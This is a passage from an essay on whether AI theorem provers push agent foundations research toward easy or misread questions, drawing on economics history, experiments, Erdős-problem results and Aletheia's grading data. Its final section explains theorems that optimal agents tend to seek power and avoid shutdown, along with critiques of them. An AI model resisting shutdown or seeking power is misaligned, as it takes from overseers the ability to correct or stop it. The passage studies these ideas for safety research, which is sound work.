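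Ngo does support agent foundations, because he hopes a better understanding of intelligence could help align neural networks that other people build without it. Theorists then wouldn't have to design an AI system from scratch, which would avoid much of the 2016 objection. He thinks Garrabrant, Demski and a few others are making very important progress, but finds it hard to explain why. Sam would see this as a reason for caution, since a judgement that others can't check could just as easily come from an intellectual fad.

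### What the sceptics would do with a prover

A sceptic would use the hours a prover saves to run experiments instead of testing more definitions. Resolution also calls for experiments, but it gives theory equal weight. Sceptics would start from a trained system's behaviour and look for a theorem only when one might explain that behaviour or suggest a fix, as with Q-learning. Provers could still be useful for that, because AI training methods raise plenty of mathematical questions.

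They would also want theorists to try out the results they already have. The outside reviewer who admired Fallenstein and Kumar's paper urged them to build their next project around one working piece of software, and to show a benefit that an expert programmer who had never used a proof assistant could understand. Dewey thought that trying to apply complete axiomatic descriptions to real AI systems would be very informative, and was the most likely way to make him more optimistic. He didn't want funders to abandon the theory, because he wanted enough of it to continue for people to find out if he was wrong. He thought MIRI, which had been spending about $2 million a year, was roughly the right size for that.

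## Do cheap proofs change which questions get worked on?

Much of the disagreement over provers is about whether researchers will leave hard questions alone when other questions become much easier to answer. Strong provers are too new for anyone to have watched a field respond to them for several years. But new methods and lucky early results have made some questions easier than the rest for other researchers, and there is some evidence of what they did next.

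### An idea that economists couldn't model

In *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics*, Paul Krugman describes how economists lost a good idea for about thirty years because they couldn't put it into a mathematical model. The idea came from Paul Rosenstein-Rodan, who in 1943 imagined moving 20,000 unemployed workers from the land into a shoe factory. The factory would probably lose money on its own, since its workers would spend only a little of their wages on shoes. But if many industries built factories at once, their workers would buy each other's products and all the factories could make a profit. So a country could stay poor even though everybody behaved sensibly, and a coordinated push could lift it out of poverty.

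The argument depends on economies of scale, which make a factory worth building only if it is large. Large firms can influence prices, but until the 1970s most of the models economists knew how to build assumed that no firm could. In the 1940s economists could still publish a persuasive argument in words, but Krugman thinks a paper like Rosenstein-Rodan's would have been unpublishable by 1970. Although nobody had refuted the idea, by the time he was a student in the 1970s it seemed "not so much wrong as meaningless".

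Economists kept studying poor countries, but they turned to Arthur Lewis's theory of surplus labour on farms, which they could model because it left out economies of scale. Krugman calls it "the model that launched a thousand papers", although he considers the evidence for surplus labour weak and the neglected idea of economies of scale more interesting. People fear that AI provers will cause a very similar shift, towards questions that are provable but irrelevant.

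In 1989, Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny finally published a model of the big push. Made-up numbers can illustrate Krugman's simplified version. Suppose every industry has 100 workers. With traditional methods, each worker earns 1 and makes one unit, which sells for 1. A modern factory needs 40 workers to start production, plus 0.4 of a worker for each unit, and has to pay each worker 1.4 to attract them. If one industry modernizes alone, its customers are no richer, so it still sells 100 units. It needs 80 workers, pays them 112 and takes in only 100. If every industry modernizes, each one employs all 100 of its workers, makes 150 units, pays 140 in wages and takes in 150.

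The model also showed that the trap is not inevitable, though the verbal argument had made it sound that way. With these numbers, the trap exists only if the modern wage is between 1.25 and 1.5. At lower wages, a factory can make a profit alone, and at higher wages, the factories lose money even together.

An AI prover would not have brought the idea back any sooner, because the algebra is trivial. Economists lacked a manageable description of how a large firm sets its price. The model supplies one by assuming that each modern firm has no modern rivals but can't charge more than traditional producers. Krugman thinks someone could have written the model in 1955.

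He compares the episode to European maps of Africa. Fifteenth-century maps showed Timbuktu and the Niger, but also people with mouths in their stomachs. As mapmakers became more careful, they stopped relying on second-hand reports, and by the eighteenth century the coastline was accurate and the interior was blank. Something similar could happen in agent foundations if checked proofs become so common that reviewers expect one in every paper. A researcher with a promising but informal idea about trust might have nowhere to publish it.

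Krugman himself thinks economists were basically right to insist on models. He argues that those who gave up on formal work, especially Albert Hirschman, led their followers into a dead end, and that some temporary loss of knowledge may be unavoidable. His account also covers only one episode, which he noticed because the idea came back. Other vague ideas from the 1950s disappeared and may have deserved to. And the economists were responding to rising standards of rigour, which isn't quite the same as proofs becoming easier to produce.

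### Settling for a ruby

Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, tested a version of the streetlight effect on 180 people in an online experiment. In each round, five players faced five mountains, each hiding a gem. Each gem had a 60 percent chance of being a topaz, 20 percent a ruby and 20 percent a diamond, worth 1, 6 and 11 respectively in one version of the game. Everyone chose a mountain, saw what all the chosen mountains contained, and then chose again. Players earned the value of their gem each time, even if several had picked the same mountain, so everyone benefited when someone else found a diamond.

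In some rounds the experimenters revealed one of the gems at the start for free. When it was a ruby, a fairly good option, the share of other mountains that players explored fell by 38.6 percentage points. Players were 56 percent less likely to find a diamond when there was one, and groups earned about 5 percent less than groups that had been told nothing. Revealing a topaz made no measurable difference.

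This could happen even if every player chose sensibly. In an example that Hoelzemann and colleagues give, the gems are worth 0, 6 and 15, with probabilities of 70, 10 and 20 percent. An unknown mountain is worth 3.6 on average, so a player who leaves a known ruby, worth 6, to explore gives up 2.4 on her first choice. She has a 20 percent chance of finding a diamond, which would earn her 9 more than the ruby on her second choice. That is an average gain of only 1.8, so she stays with the ruby. But the other four players could also have switched to her diamond, so her exploring would have gained the group 9 on average. If everyone stays with the ruby, each player earns 12. Players who don't know where any gem is explore all five mountains, find a diamond about two-thirds of the time, and earn about 14.6 each.

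Wentworth's explanation of the streetlight effect assumes that researchers avoid hard problems and that funders can't tell what matters. Hoelzemann and colleagues get the effect without either assumption. In agent foundations, the ruby might be another theorem about programs that read each other's code, which a prover will settle and other researchers will find mildly interesting. A researcher could know that a better question exists and still be better off, in her own career, leaving the search for it to others.

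However, provers can also make exploring faster. Suppose the player could look behind an unknown mountain in a third of a turn and spend the rest of the turn on the ruby. She would give up only 0.8 on average to gain 1.8, so she would look. A prover speeds up exploring in this way when a researcher already has an unfamiliar definition to try.

The effect also depends on how much people lose by following others. When a mountain paid nothing if more than three players chose it, revealing a ruby no longer reduced earnings, though players still explored less. When only one player could profit from each mountain, the effect disappeared. Followers in science seem to lose relatively little. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite a finding that follow-up projects receive about 79 percent as many citations as similar projects that came first.

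They then looked for the same pattern in genetics. In 1982, researchers found a moderate link between Tangier disease, a rare condition that causes very low levels of "good" cholesterol, and a gene called APOA1. Much of the later work focused on that gene, and researchers didn't identify the real cause, a different gene, until 1999. Early studies of Gardner syndrome, a disorder of the colon, found only weak genetic links, so researchers searched more widely and identified the cause by 1991.

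Across several thousand diseases, those with a middling candidate gene before 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough afterwards than those with only poor candidates. The middling candidate delayed a breakthrough by 2.8 years on average. Diseases with middling candidates might be harder to begin with, so Hoelzemann and colleagues used the fact that genes people share with laboratory mice are cheaper to study. Scientists tend to study these genes first, and how promising they turn out to be for a particular disease is largely luck. The results held when the comparison relied on that luck.

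This is probably the best evidence that low cost itself can influence what researchers study, because the price of an experiment affected which genes scientists tried first, and middling results kept them working on those genes. But the working paper has not been peer-reviewed. The score it uses to rank genes also rises partly with the number of sources that support a link, so it partly reflects how much attention a gene has already received.

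### Scientists who use AI

The largest study of AI's effect on what scientists work on is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Nature, 2026). It covers 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology from 1980 to 2025. Hao, Xu and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts with a language model and found about 311,000 papers (0.75 percent) whose research had used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and began leading projects 1.37 years earlier.

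To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues turned each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to the farthest paper. This distance was typically 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers than for others. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of about two hundred subfields.

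That seems to fit the streetlight argument, in which individuals do better while the field narrows. But the comparison is between two sets of papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole covers fewer topics than it would have without AI. If scientists wrote the AI papers in addition to everything else they would have written, those papers could be tightly clustered without narrowing science as a whole. Papers that share a tool may also resemble each other whatever the tool is, so it would help to know whether papers that use electron microscopes are equally clustered.

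The advantage to individuals is just as hard to interpret, because ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories may both publish more and adopt AI sooner. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists whose careers had started similarly, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish causation. Settling the matter would require giving AI tools to some laboratories at random and withholding them from others. The correlation is still some evidence for the streetlight argument, which would be in doubt if AI papers had covered more ground.

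Hao and colleagues also looked at why scientists used AI more on some topics than others. The amount of available data seemed to matter a great deal, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and priority for funders explained almost none of the difference. They worry that questions about the origins of natural phenomena, where data are scarce, will be neglected.

Their findings may not carry over to provers. They left out mathematics and computer science, and most of the AI in their sample was older software that finds patterns in large datasets. A prover needs an exact statement of the question instead of a dataset about it, and exact statements are scarce in different areas than datasets are. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) cites the Nature study but calls AI's overall effect on scientific creativity theoretically ambiguous, since AI may help with searches close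 to what is known while discouraging more distant ones. One of Hao and colleagues' own results suggests broadening, since the papers that cite a given AI paper cover 3.46 percent more ground, on average, than those that cite a paper without AI.

### Which Erdős problems AI has solved

Mathematics offers more direct evidence about provers. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a January 2026 proof as the first time an AI system autonomously solved one of Paul Erdős's problems with no earlier solution found. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced an informal argument, and Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, turned it into a Lean proof. A Google DeepMind system had solved the main case of problem 1051, about whether certain infinite sums are irrational, in a batch of four that DeepMind reported in December 2025. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes another AI system that then formalized that proof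 and several others. A Nature news story reported that Liam Price, who had no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve problem 1196 with a strategy that surprised specialists.

These are all successes, so they don't show how often provers fail or on which problems. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 Erdős problems then available in Lean, out of more than 1,200 in the catalogue. It solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. Two of the nine are variants of the numbered problems, and one of those variants did not come from Erdős.

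One of the nine concerns numbers that can be written with only the digits 0 and 1. In base 3 these are 0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on, and in base 4 they are 0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on. The question, open since 1996, was whether the sums of a number from the first list and a number from the second always make up at least some fixed share, above zero, of the whole numbers up to any point you choose. AlphaProof Nexus proved that they don't, using places where a power of 3 is close to a power of 4.

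Tsoukalas and colleagues say their successes are concentrated in combinatorics, number theory and convex optimization, where Lean's library is mature and problems often break into manageable pieces. This is plausible, but the nine Erdős problems are poor evidence for it, because Erdős mostly asked about number theory and combinatorics, and the system attempted only problems already stated in Lean. A proper test would compare success rates on similarly difficult problems in different fields. The system also solved two of four hand-picked open problems in algebraic geometry, a far better rate than nine in 353, but four such problems are also weak evidence.

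The nine are also weak evidence of what mathematicians choose to work on, because nobody chose them; the system tried everything on the list. This approach might even weaken the pull toward easy questions, since a researcher who can try every problem doesn't have to decide in advance which ones look tractable. But most attempts fail, and Tsoukalas and colleagues note that finding the tractable problems was a significant expense.

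The team's work with mathematicians is better evidence about how questions get chosen. A famous conjecture in graph theory says that any network of at least three points joined by lines is determined by a set of unlabelled pictures, each showing the network with a different point and its lines removed. With help from another AI system, the team formulated two variants for networks whose points fall into two groups, with lines only between the groups. AlphaProof Nexus proved one of them.

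This move from a famous question to one that a prover can settle follows mathematicians' long-standing practice of trying special cases first, though a sceptic could call it drift. The system couldn't prove that a proposed method for reconstructing the network always works, but its partial proofs still clarified the problem and led the team to simpler versions of the conjectures.

Special cases can also be very important. *From Solvers to Research* notes that one result in OpenAI's October release is narrower than the conjecture it relates to. The Riemann hypothesis implies that a certain function has no zeros with real part greater than 1/2, and the claimed result rules them out only for real part greater than 7/8. If it is correct, it will be very important even though it answers an easier question. So we can't measure drift just by counting how often people prove something narrower than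 the original problem, because someone has to judge what each narrower result is worth.

AlphaProof Nexus also proved a conjecture about networks that Graffiti, a computer program, had proposed thirty years earlier, in 1996. Tsoukalas and colleagues see an opportunity to combine the two steps, so that AI systems would propose conjectures and prove them without a mathematician posing the question.

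### What agent foundations researchers have chosen so far

Agent foundations already has a supply of questions for AI provers in the Math for AI Safety repository, a public collection of AI-generated open problems. The repository shows that questions have become easy to produce, but it isn't evidence that researchers have changed what they work on. To establish that, we would need to know who has taken up the problems and what they would otherwise have done.

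The repository could distort the field even if nobody preferred easy questions. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that it contained 200 problems, 40 of them important, and that a prover run on all of them solved 5 percent of the important problems and 20 percent of the others. That would produce 2 important results and 32 unimportant ones, so important work would make up 20 percent of the problems but only about 6 percent of the results. Anyone who judged the field by its published theorems would think researchers had lost interest in the important problems, when in fact the prover had solved a smaller fraction of them.

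There are few examples of what people have chosen to work on, and they are mixed. Gillen's team at Resolution chose topics that were central to the field long before strong provers existed. The researchers who worked on natural latents used a prover to return to the theorem they had originally wanted, and afterwards several people spent their time lowering a constant in it. Both happened within a few weeks on the same problem, so even the one well-documented case doesn't show whether provers lead people toward relevant questions or away from them.

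Nobody appears to have compared what the field worked on before and after provers became strong. One could collect all its papers from 2025, as a baseline, and from 2027, hide the dates and authors, and ask several people to judge whether each paper introduces a new concept or extends a familiar toy problem. But the field may be too small for this to reveal much. Suppose it produced 40 papers in each year, and the number extending familiar toy problems rose from 20 to 24. Even if researchers' habits hadn't changed, chance would produce a rise at least that large about one time in five.

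If papers in 2027 are more mathematical, provers would be only one possible reason, because Resolution also has a large new grant, newcomers are joining the field, and many people's expectations about AI have shifted. Comparing researchers who use provers heavily with similar researchers who don't would be more informative, although the heavy users may already have preferred clean problems.

### Whether funders can counter the pull

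Funders can assess a theorem's relevance separately from its difficulty. In 2016, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers admired the technique in a MIRI paper and still rated it less promising than usual as safety research. But reviewers in the same round underestimated the work that led to logical induction. A strict test of relevance might have stopped that work before anyone could see what it would lead to.

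Screening proposals for relevance also works less well as the number of irrelevant proposals grows. Suppose a funder receives 20 relevant proposals and 20 irrelevant ones, and its reviewers approve 80 percent of the relevant ones and 20 percent of the others. It funds 16 relevant projects and 4 irrelevant ones. Now suppose provers make impressive preliminary theorems so easy to produce that the funder receives 200 irrelevant proposals, and still only 20 relevant ones. The same reviewers approve 40 of the irrelevant proposals, and fewer than three in ten of the approved projects are relevant. A funder with a fixed budget would have to choose among the approved proposals, which its reviewers had already failed to tell apart.

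The mountain experiment also suggests making it less rewarding to follow other people. A funder could pay well for the first theorem about a new kind of agent and very little for the tenth. This would encourage exploration without anyone having to predict which unexplored question matters most, though it might also encourage people to present old problems as new. The results in Nature are less encouraging, since funders' priorities had almost no connection with where scientists used AI. If this is true of provers too, researchers will use them where they work best, whatever funders prioritize.

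Funders could also improve the evidence by asking projects to disclose every target they attempted, including the failures, and any known differences between the informal question and its formal version, as *From Solvers to Research* recommends for AI mathematics. Agent foundations researchers could write down the intended question before they start a prover, just as Hoelzemann and colleagues registered the plan for their experiment before they ran it. Readers could then see how often the final theorem answered a different question. They would still have to read the reasons for each change, because researchers sometimes change the question after finding a better one.

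## Does the proved statement answer the question that was meant?

A researcher can work on an important topic and still prove a statement that doesn't answer the question she had in mind. For example, she might set out to learn when an agent can trust its successor and end up with a correct theorem about a related question. Nobody has counted how often this happens in agent foundations, but a team led by Google DeepMind has counted it for Erdős problems.

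### Correct answers to the wrong question

In December 2025, the team ran an AI system named Aletheia on the 700 problems that Bloom's database then listed as open. Aletheia, which DeepMind introduced in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, 2026), writes proofs in prose, checks them and revises them. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), it has produced a paper in arithmetic geometry without human intervention.

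Aletheia's own checks left 212 answers that might be right. Mathematicians graded 200 of them (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). The other 12 were too ambiguous to grade, for example because the question was open-ended.

| Grade | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but missed the intended question | 50 | 25% |
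| Correct, and answered the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Nearly four in five of the correct answers did not address the intended question. Of the 13 that did, nine were to problems that turned out to have solutions in the literature already, and two of the other four solved only part of a problem. The team's experts thought none of those four would make a research paper on its own.

Most of the misses happened because Aletheia chose a legitimate but unintended meaning for a technical term. The team hadn't given it the conventions on Bloom's website. For example, mathematicians use "convolution" for two ways of combining functions f and g. One adds up f(a)g(b) over all pairs of numbers with a + b = n, and the other over all pairs with ab = n. A question that is hard for one may be easy for the other. In other cases, somebody had copied the problem wrongly or Erdős had left something out.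 The team spent longest finding out whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem, which took more work than checking the proofs.

These figures don't imply that most of the 700 statements were faulty, because a misreading that makes a problem easier also makes the system more likely to solve it. Suppose Aletheia misread only 70 of the problems in this way, and solved 70 percent of those and 2 percent of the rest. It would have produced 49 correct answers that missed the question and about 13 that didn't, which is very close to what happened. Misreadings will therefore be much more common among the theorems a prover has proved than among the problems it tried.

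Lean would have helped with only part of this. In *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem* (Asher, 2026), a discussion among Lean users, Joseph Myers said that formal proofs could help separate the 137 flawed answers from the 63 correct ones, but would do much less to show whether a correct answer was interesting. Kevin Barreto, one of Feng's coauthors, said he had pushed for AI to formalize the answers. His colleagues declined because someone would have had to check that every formal statement was right.

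### A graph with too many points

The misreadings weren't always silly. Erdős problem 75 is about graphs, which are points with lines between some of them. The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Some infinite graphs need infinitely many colours, and problem 75 concerns those that need ℵ₁, the smallest infinity larger than the number of whole numbers.

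The question is whether such a graph can look simple in every finite piece. More exactly, for every ε above zero, every large enough piece with n points should contain more than n^(1−ε) points with no lines between them. The share of such points can shrink as the pieces get larger, but only very slowly.

Aletheia answered yes, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The theorem gives graphs that need ℵ₁ colours although their finite pieces need very few. In one such graph, every piece that needs k colours has at least 2^(2^(k−3)) points. A piece that needs eight colours then has at least 2³² points, or about 4.3 billion, so seven colours are enough for any piece with a million points. At least a seventh of those points have the same colour, so no line joins any two of them. In larger pieces, the number of colours grows so slowly that the graph still meets the requirement.

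The proof is correct, and the problem as listed was not trivial. But the listed problem allowed a graph of any size, and when the team consulted outside experts, it discovered that the intended problem also required the graph to have only ℵ₁ points. A graph can't need more colours than it has points, so Erdős wanted to know whether this could happen in a graph of the smallest size that could need ℵ₁ colours.

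Another DeepMind model proved a stronger version of the listed problem, in which the unconnected points have to make up at least some fixed share of every finite piece. Each point of its graph is a pair (x, y), with x before y in a very large ordered set, and a line joins (x, y) to (y, z). To find unconnected points in a finite piece, you can toss a coin for each element that appears in its pairs, then keep the pairs whose first element came up heads and whose second came up tails. No line joins two of these pairs, because the element they share would have to be both heads and tails. On average you keep a quarter of the pairs, so some outcome of the tosses must keep at least a quarter.

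This argument is short and elegant, but the ordered set has more than ℵ₁ elements, so the graph has too many points. Mathematicians also had to repair another step by assuming the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the usual axioms neither prove nor refute. They later found essentially the same argument in a 1982 paper by Erdős and two colleagues.

Erdős himself made the original mistake. He left out the condition on the number of points in one of his later papers, and Bloom's website accurately copied the problem from there. He had included the condition in the 1982 paper and in one other.

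### Questions without an agreed meaning

Mathematicians could recover the intended version of problem 75 because Erdős had written it down elsewhere, but this isn't always so easy. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* says that the problem was vague when AI solved it and that Erdős's intent was unclear. Ralf Stephan, another Lean user in the Aletheia discussion, said that Erdős relied on hidden assumptions and that his writing alone often can't yield an unambiguous statement. Still, experts share enough conventions that they can usually agree when an answer has missed the point.

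Agent foundations has much less to fall back on. Suppose a program plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. It defects, so the copy defects too, and each gets 1. What would the program have got if it had cooperated? There are at least three ways to make this question exact:

| What "if it had cooperated" means | What the program would have got |
|---|---|
| The ordinary "if … then" of logic | Any amount you like |
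| Change this program's choice and leave the copy alone | Less than 1, because the copy still defects |
| Change what their shared code does | 2, because the copy cooperates too |

The first version is useless. In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. Since the program doesn't cooperate, "if it cooperates, it gets 2" and "if it cooperates, it gets a million" are both true, and a prover could prove both. Most people would notice the mistake. But the other two versions are both sensible, and decision theorists disagree about which one an agent should use. A prover could produce any number of correct theorems about either without settling which version the researcher should have meant, and the researcher can't look up the answer in an earlier paper.

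One participant in *mathematicians are feeling the doom* compares this kind of work with computability theory, where most problems are intractable because programs are so varied. Researchers there make progress on problems with enough structure. The participant notes that agent foundations has involved proofs about programs from the beginning, and advises making problems tractable without losing "all their relevance to AI". This allows for some loss, which is reasonable because every formal variant leaves something out. But a researcher who keeps adding assumptions until the prover succeeds may lose a little relevance each time, and it is hard to tell when she has lost too much if nobody can state the original question exactly.

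In another online discussion, a commenter argued that the core difficulty in alignment is more in producing definitions and statements than in proving theorems, and that a proof assistant therefore doesn't help. Someone replied that people who have proved many theorems sometimes learn to come up with them, and asked why language models should be different. That is a fair question, but the Aletheia results aren't evidence either way, because Aletheia took its problems from a list.

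Better provers should make fewer of the mistakes that Aletheia made. Suppose a much stronger system still misread 70 of the 700 problems, and solved 95 percent of the misread problems and 40 percent of the rest. Only about a fifth of its correct answers would miss the intended question. In agent foundations, though, most formal variants may miss it. If 630 of 700 variants did, the same system, solving at the same rates, would prove about 600 theorems that missed the intended question and 28 that answered it.

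Answers that miss the point can also help people repair a question. Feng and colleagues plan to propose revised statements for the problems where Aletheia's answers were correct but missed the point. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke list the correction of a misprint in problem 1041 among their results on Erdős problems. An agent foundations researcher may likewise discover what she meant by seeing a theorem that clearly fails to capture it. The faster loop between proofs and definitions gives her this benefit only if she notices the mismatch.

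### Why correctness is not enough

Even a statement that expresses exactly what its author meant may not be worth proving. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, call a proof correct if someone could translate it into a formal system. They argue that a correct proof can still be useless to mathematicians. The theorem may be trivial or concern objects that have no bearing on anything else mathematicians care about, or the proof may show that the theorem is true without helping anyone understand why.

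Like Bessis, they think much of the most important work in mathematics lies in its definitions. They quote the mathematician Yuri Manin, who wrote that mathematicians are more troubled when they are unsure what an author wants to say than when they are unsure whether it is correct. This describes the difficulty with counterfactuals well.

Weatherall and Wolfson also argue that wrong proofs can be valuable. In 1895, Henri Poincaré founded algebraic topology with a paper full of errors. In a later supplement, he falsely claimed that a certain test always identifies a three-dimensional sphere. The mistake led him to a space that passes the test but isn't a sphere, and then to the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians took about a century to prove. The false theorem about natural latents was useful in a similar way, on a much smaller scale, because it led its authors to spell out what they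 wanted to measure.

The argument applies to the theorems that agent foundations has produced so far, because they are mostly meant to help people understand agents. But it can be useful just to know that a theorem is true. Weatherall and Wolfson grant this for theorems that help to prove others. AI safety might have a stronger exception. If somebody could prove that a particular AI system would never disable its own off switch, people would want that proof even if it taught them nothing.

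Weatherall and Wolfson judge a theorem by whether it interests mathematicians in some area. Specialists may care about a different statement from the famous one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* says that, for one famous conjecture, experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which remains wide open. In agent foundations, it also matters whether the theorem helps anyone understand AI systems, and a theorem could easily interest logicians without doing that.

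### Measuring what mathematicians find interesting

If software could recognize interesting theorems, researchers could use it to sort through what provers produce. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tried to infer what mathematicians value from the theorems they single out. The main data came from Mathlib, whose contributors list the main results at the top of many files. Gangloff also recorded which theorems have names and which appear on curated lists, such as a well-known list of 100 great theorems.

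Gangloff then fitted a simple statistical model to features of each theorem, such as the lengths of its statement, its proof and the chain of earlier results it rests on. Given a theorem that contributors had listed as a main result and an unlisted one from the same area, the model ranked the listed one higher 78 percent of the time. The figure was 83 percent both for theorems on the curated lists and for named theorems. A language model given only the statements scored 76 percent for main results, 81 percent for theorems on the curated lists and 77 percent for named theorems.

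The three groups of theorems overlap very little, but a single set of weights predicts all three almost as well as separate sets do. Theorems score higher when their proofs are long relative to their statements, especially if the proof rests on a long chain of results from several areas. Including the extent to which later theorems relied on a result did not improve the predictions.

So mathematicians' choices are fairly predictable once a theorem has a proof. Before then, a researcher has only the statement, which in ordinary papers is a weak guide to those choices. Gangloff tested the method on about 20,000 papers by predicting which results the authors had mentioned in their introductions. Using only features of the statement, the method picked the right result from a pair 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A language model was right 67 percent of the time.

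The method also works badly on the choice that matters most for drift within a question. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of 1,467 theorems, for example by weakening them or restricting them to special cases. The statistical model at first did well at finding the original, mostly by relying on the text before the theorem in its file, which someone had written to lead up to that theorem. Without that text, it ranked the original first in 33 percent of groups, against 21 percent for guessing, and this small advantage didn't carry over to kinds of variant it wasn't trained on. A researcher choosing between the theorem she wants and a weaker one that her prover can handle would get almost no help from it.

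The model also had trouble with definitions, and could tell the main ones in a Mathlib file from the others only 61 percent of the time. Judging them by their later use was right 68 percent of the time, and Gangloff concludes that people value definitions for what they make possible. This is a problem for agent foundations, where a researcher's most valuable contribution may be a new definition of trust that nobody has used yet.

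None of this measures relevance to trained systems. Gangloff studied only the choices of people doing mathematics, and notes that scientists value mathematics differently, for what it lets them model, compute or predict. The features also have no obvious connection to AI. The theorem that two FairBots cooperate has a two-sentence proof, which would probably count against it, although many people in agent foundations consider the theorem important. One could train a similar model on theorems that have changed how somebody builds or tests AI systems, but agent foundations would supply very few examples, whereas Gangloff had more than 3,000 main results to learn from.

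Anyone who used such a score to award grants would also face Goodhart's law. Feng and colleagues note that AI proofs are often more complicated than necessary. If longer proofs raise the score, a prover could make a dull theorem look interesting by proving it clumsily.

### Checks before proving

Researchers can catch some mismatches before they start a prover by writing down what each possible answer would change. Suppose a researcher wants to prove that three programs can cooperate by reading each other's code. If she would go on to study four programs whatever the answer, the result probably won't affect what she thinks about AI systems. She has a better reason to ask if a negative answer would make her doubt that real systems would still cooperate in larger groups.

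She can also try trivial cases. Suppose she defines an agent as trusting its successor if the agent never blocks anything the successor does. Every agent then trusts a successor that does nothing. Worse, an agent that can't block anything trusts every successor. Her definition leaves out the agent's reasons for not blocking the successor, and she can see this in a few minutes without proving anything.

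A prover can help catch theorems whose assumptions contradict each other. Such a theorem is true but applies to nothing, and Lean will accept it. A researcher can first ask the prover to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone. If it finds one, she has to change the assumptions. If it doesn't, there may still be one it missed.

Then she can give the formal statement to a colleague who hasn't heard the question, and ask for a description in plain words. If the colleague writes "the agent never stops its successor" and she meant to ask whether the agent has good grounds for confidence, the formal statement doesn't capture her question. The colleague shouldn't see her own description first, because people tend to read what they expect into a formula. A language model could write the description instead, but if it also wrote the formal statement, it might repeat its own misunderstanding.

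Problem 75 would have passed most of these checks. The listed version was not trivial, and a faithful translation back into prose would have matched Bloom's website, because the mistake was already in the paper that the website copied. People found the mistake by asking experts who knew what the problem was for. Agent foundations researchers can do this more easily because whoever posed the question is usually still alive, though that person may not know exactly what the question means.

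When proofs are easy to get, it makes sense to leave the checks on a long list of problems until afterwards. At half an hour each, checking all 700 Erdős problems would have taken 350 hours, while checking only the 63 with correct answers would have taken about 32. But a researcher with only five candidate statements can check them all in an afternoon, before she has a theorem she would be sorry to give up.

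## What theorems about idealized agents have shown about trained systems

A theorem can answer the question its author had in mind and still not apply to the AI systems people build. Researchers have begun to find out how far four results about idealized agents apply to these systems. The results concern seeking power, accepting shutdown, having a model of the world, and cooperating with a program whose code is visible. All four predate today's AI provers, so we can also ask what would have changed if proofs had been easy to produce.

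### Why most goals seem to favour staying on

Many people in AI safety expect capable AI systems to seek power and resist shutdown whatever their goals are, because an agent that is switched off can do little to achieve any goal. Others think this expectation projects human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

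The researchers used a standard model from reinforcement learning, which trains programs by reward. In the model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and gets a certain reward for each step it spends in a state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. They wanted to know what optimal policies have in common when the rewards could be almost anything.

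An agent might face a permanent choice between accepting shutdown and settling in one of two rooms. The three outcomes give rewards of 1, 2 and 3 per step, in some order. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of the six possible orders, and in the other four an optimal agent avoids shutdown. With 1,000 rooms and a different reward for every outcome, shutdown would be best in one of every 1,001 arrangements.

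The theorems define "most" by taking any set of rewards, shuffling them among the states in every possible way, and comparing how many arrangements favour each option. Turner and colleagues proved that agents maximizing their long-run average reward tend to avoid any single state they could never leave, provided they can settle in at least two others. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal not to die straight away, although most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

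They also gave an exact definition of power:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in state s, V(s) is the most total reward the agent can collect starting from s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The average is over many possible reward functions. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can still choose between two rooms has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

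This already differs from the original worry that AI systems would take power over people. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that money would help with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank because he also cares about other people and the law. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, and acknowledged that they had no formal account of when seeking power in their sense disempowers others.

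The count also depends on how one divides the world into states. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. With ten dream states and the same two rooms, a dream state has the highest reward in ten of every twelve arrangements. By the same reasoning, most optimal agents would enter Dreamland. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would value such similar states about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but accepting it means giving up the counting argument, which was the reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown.

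### Turner's change of mind

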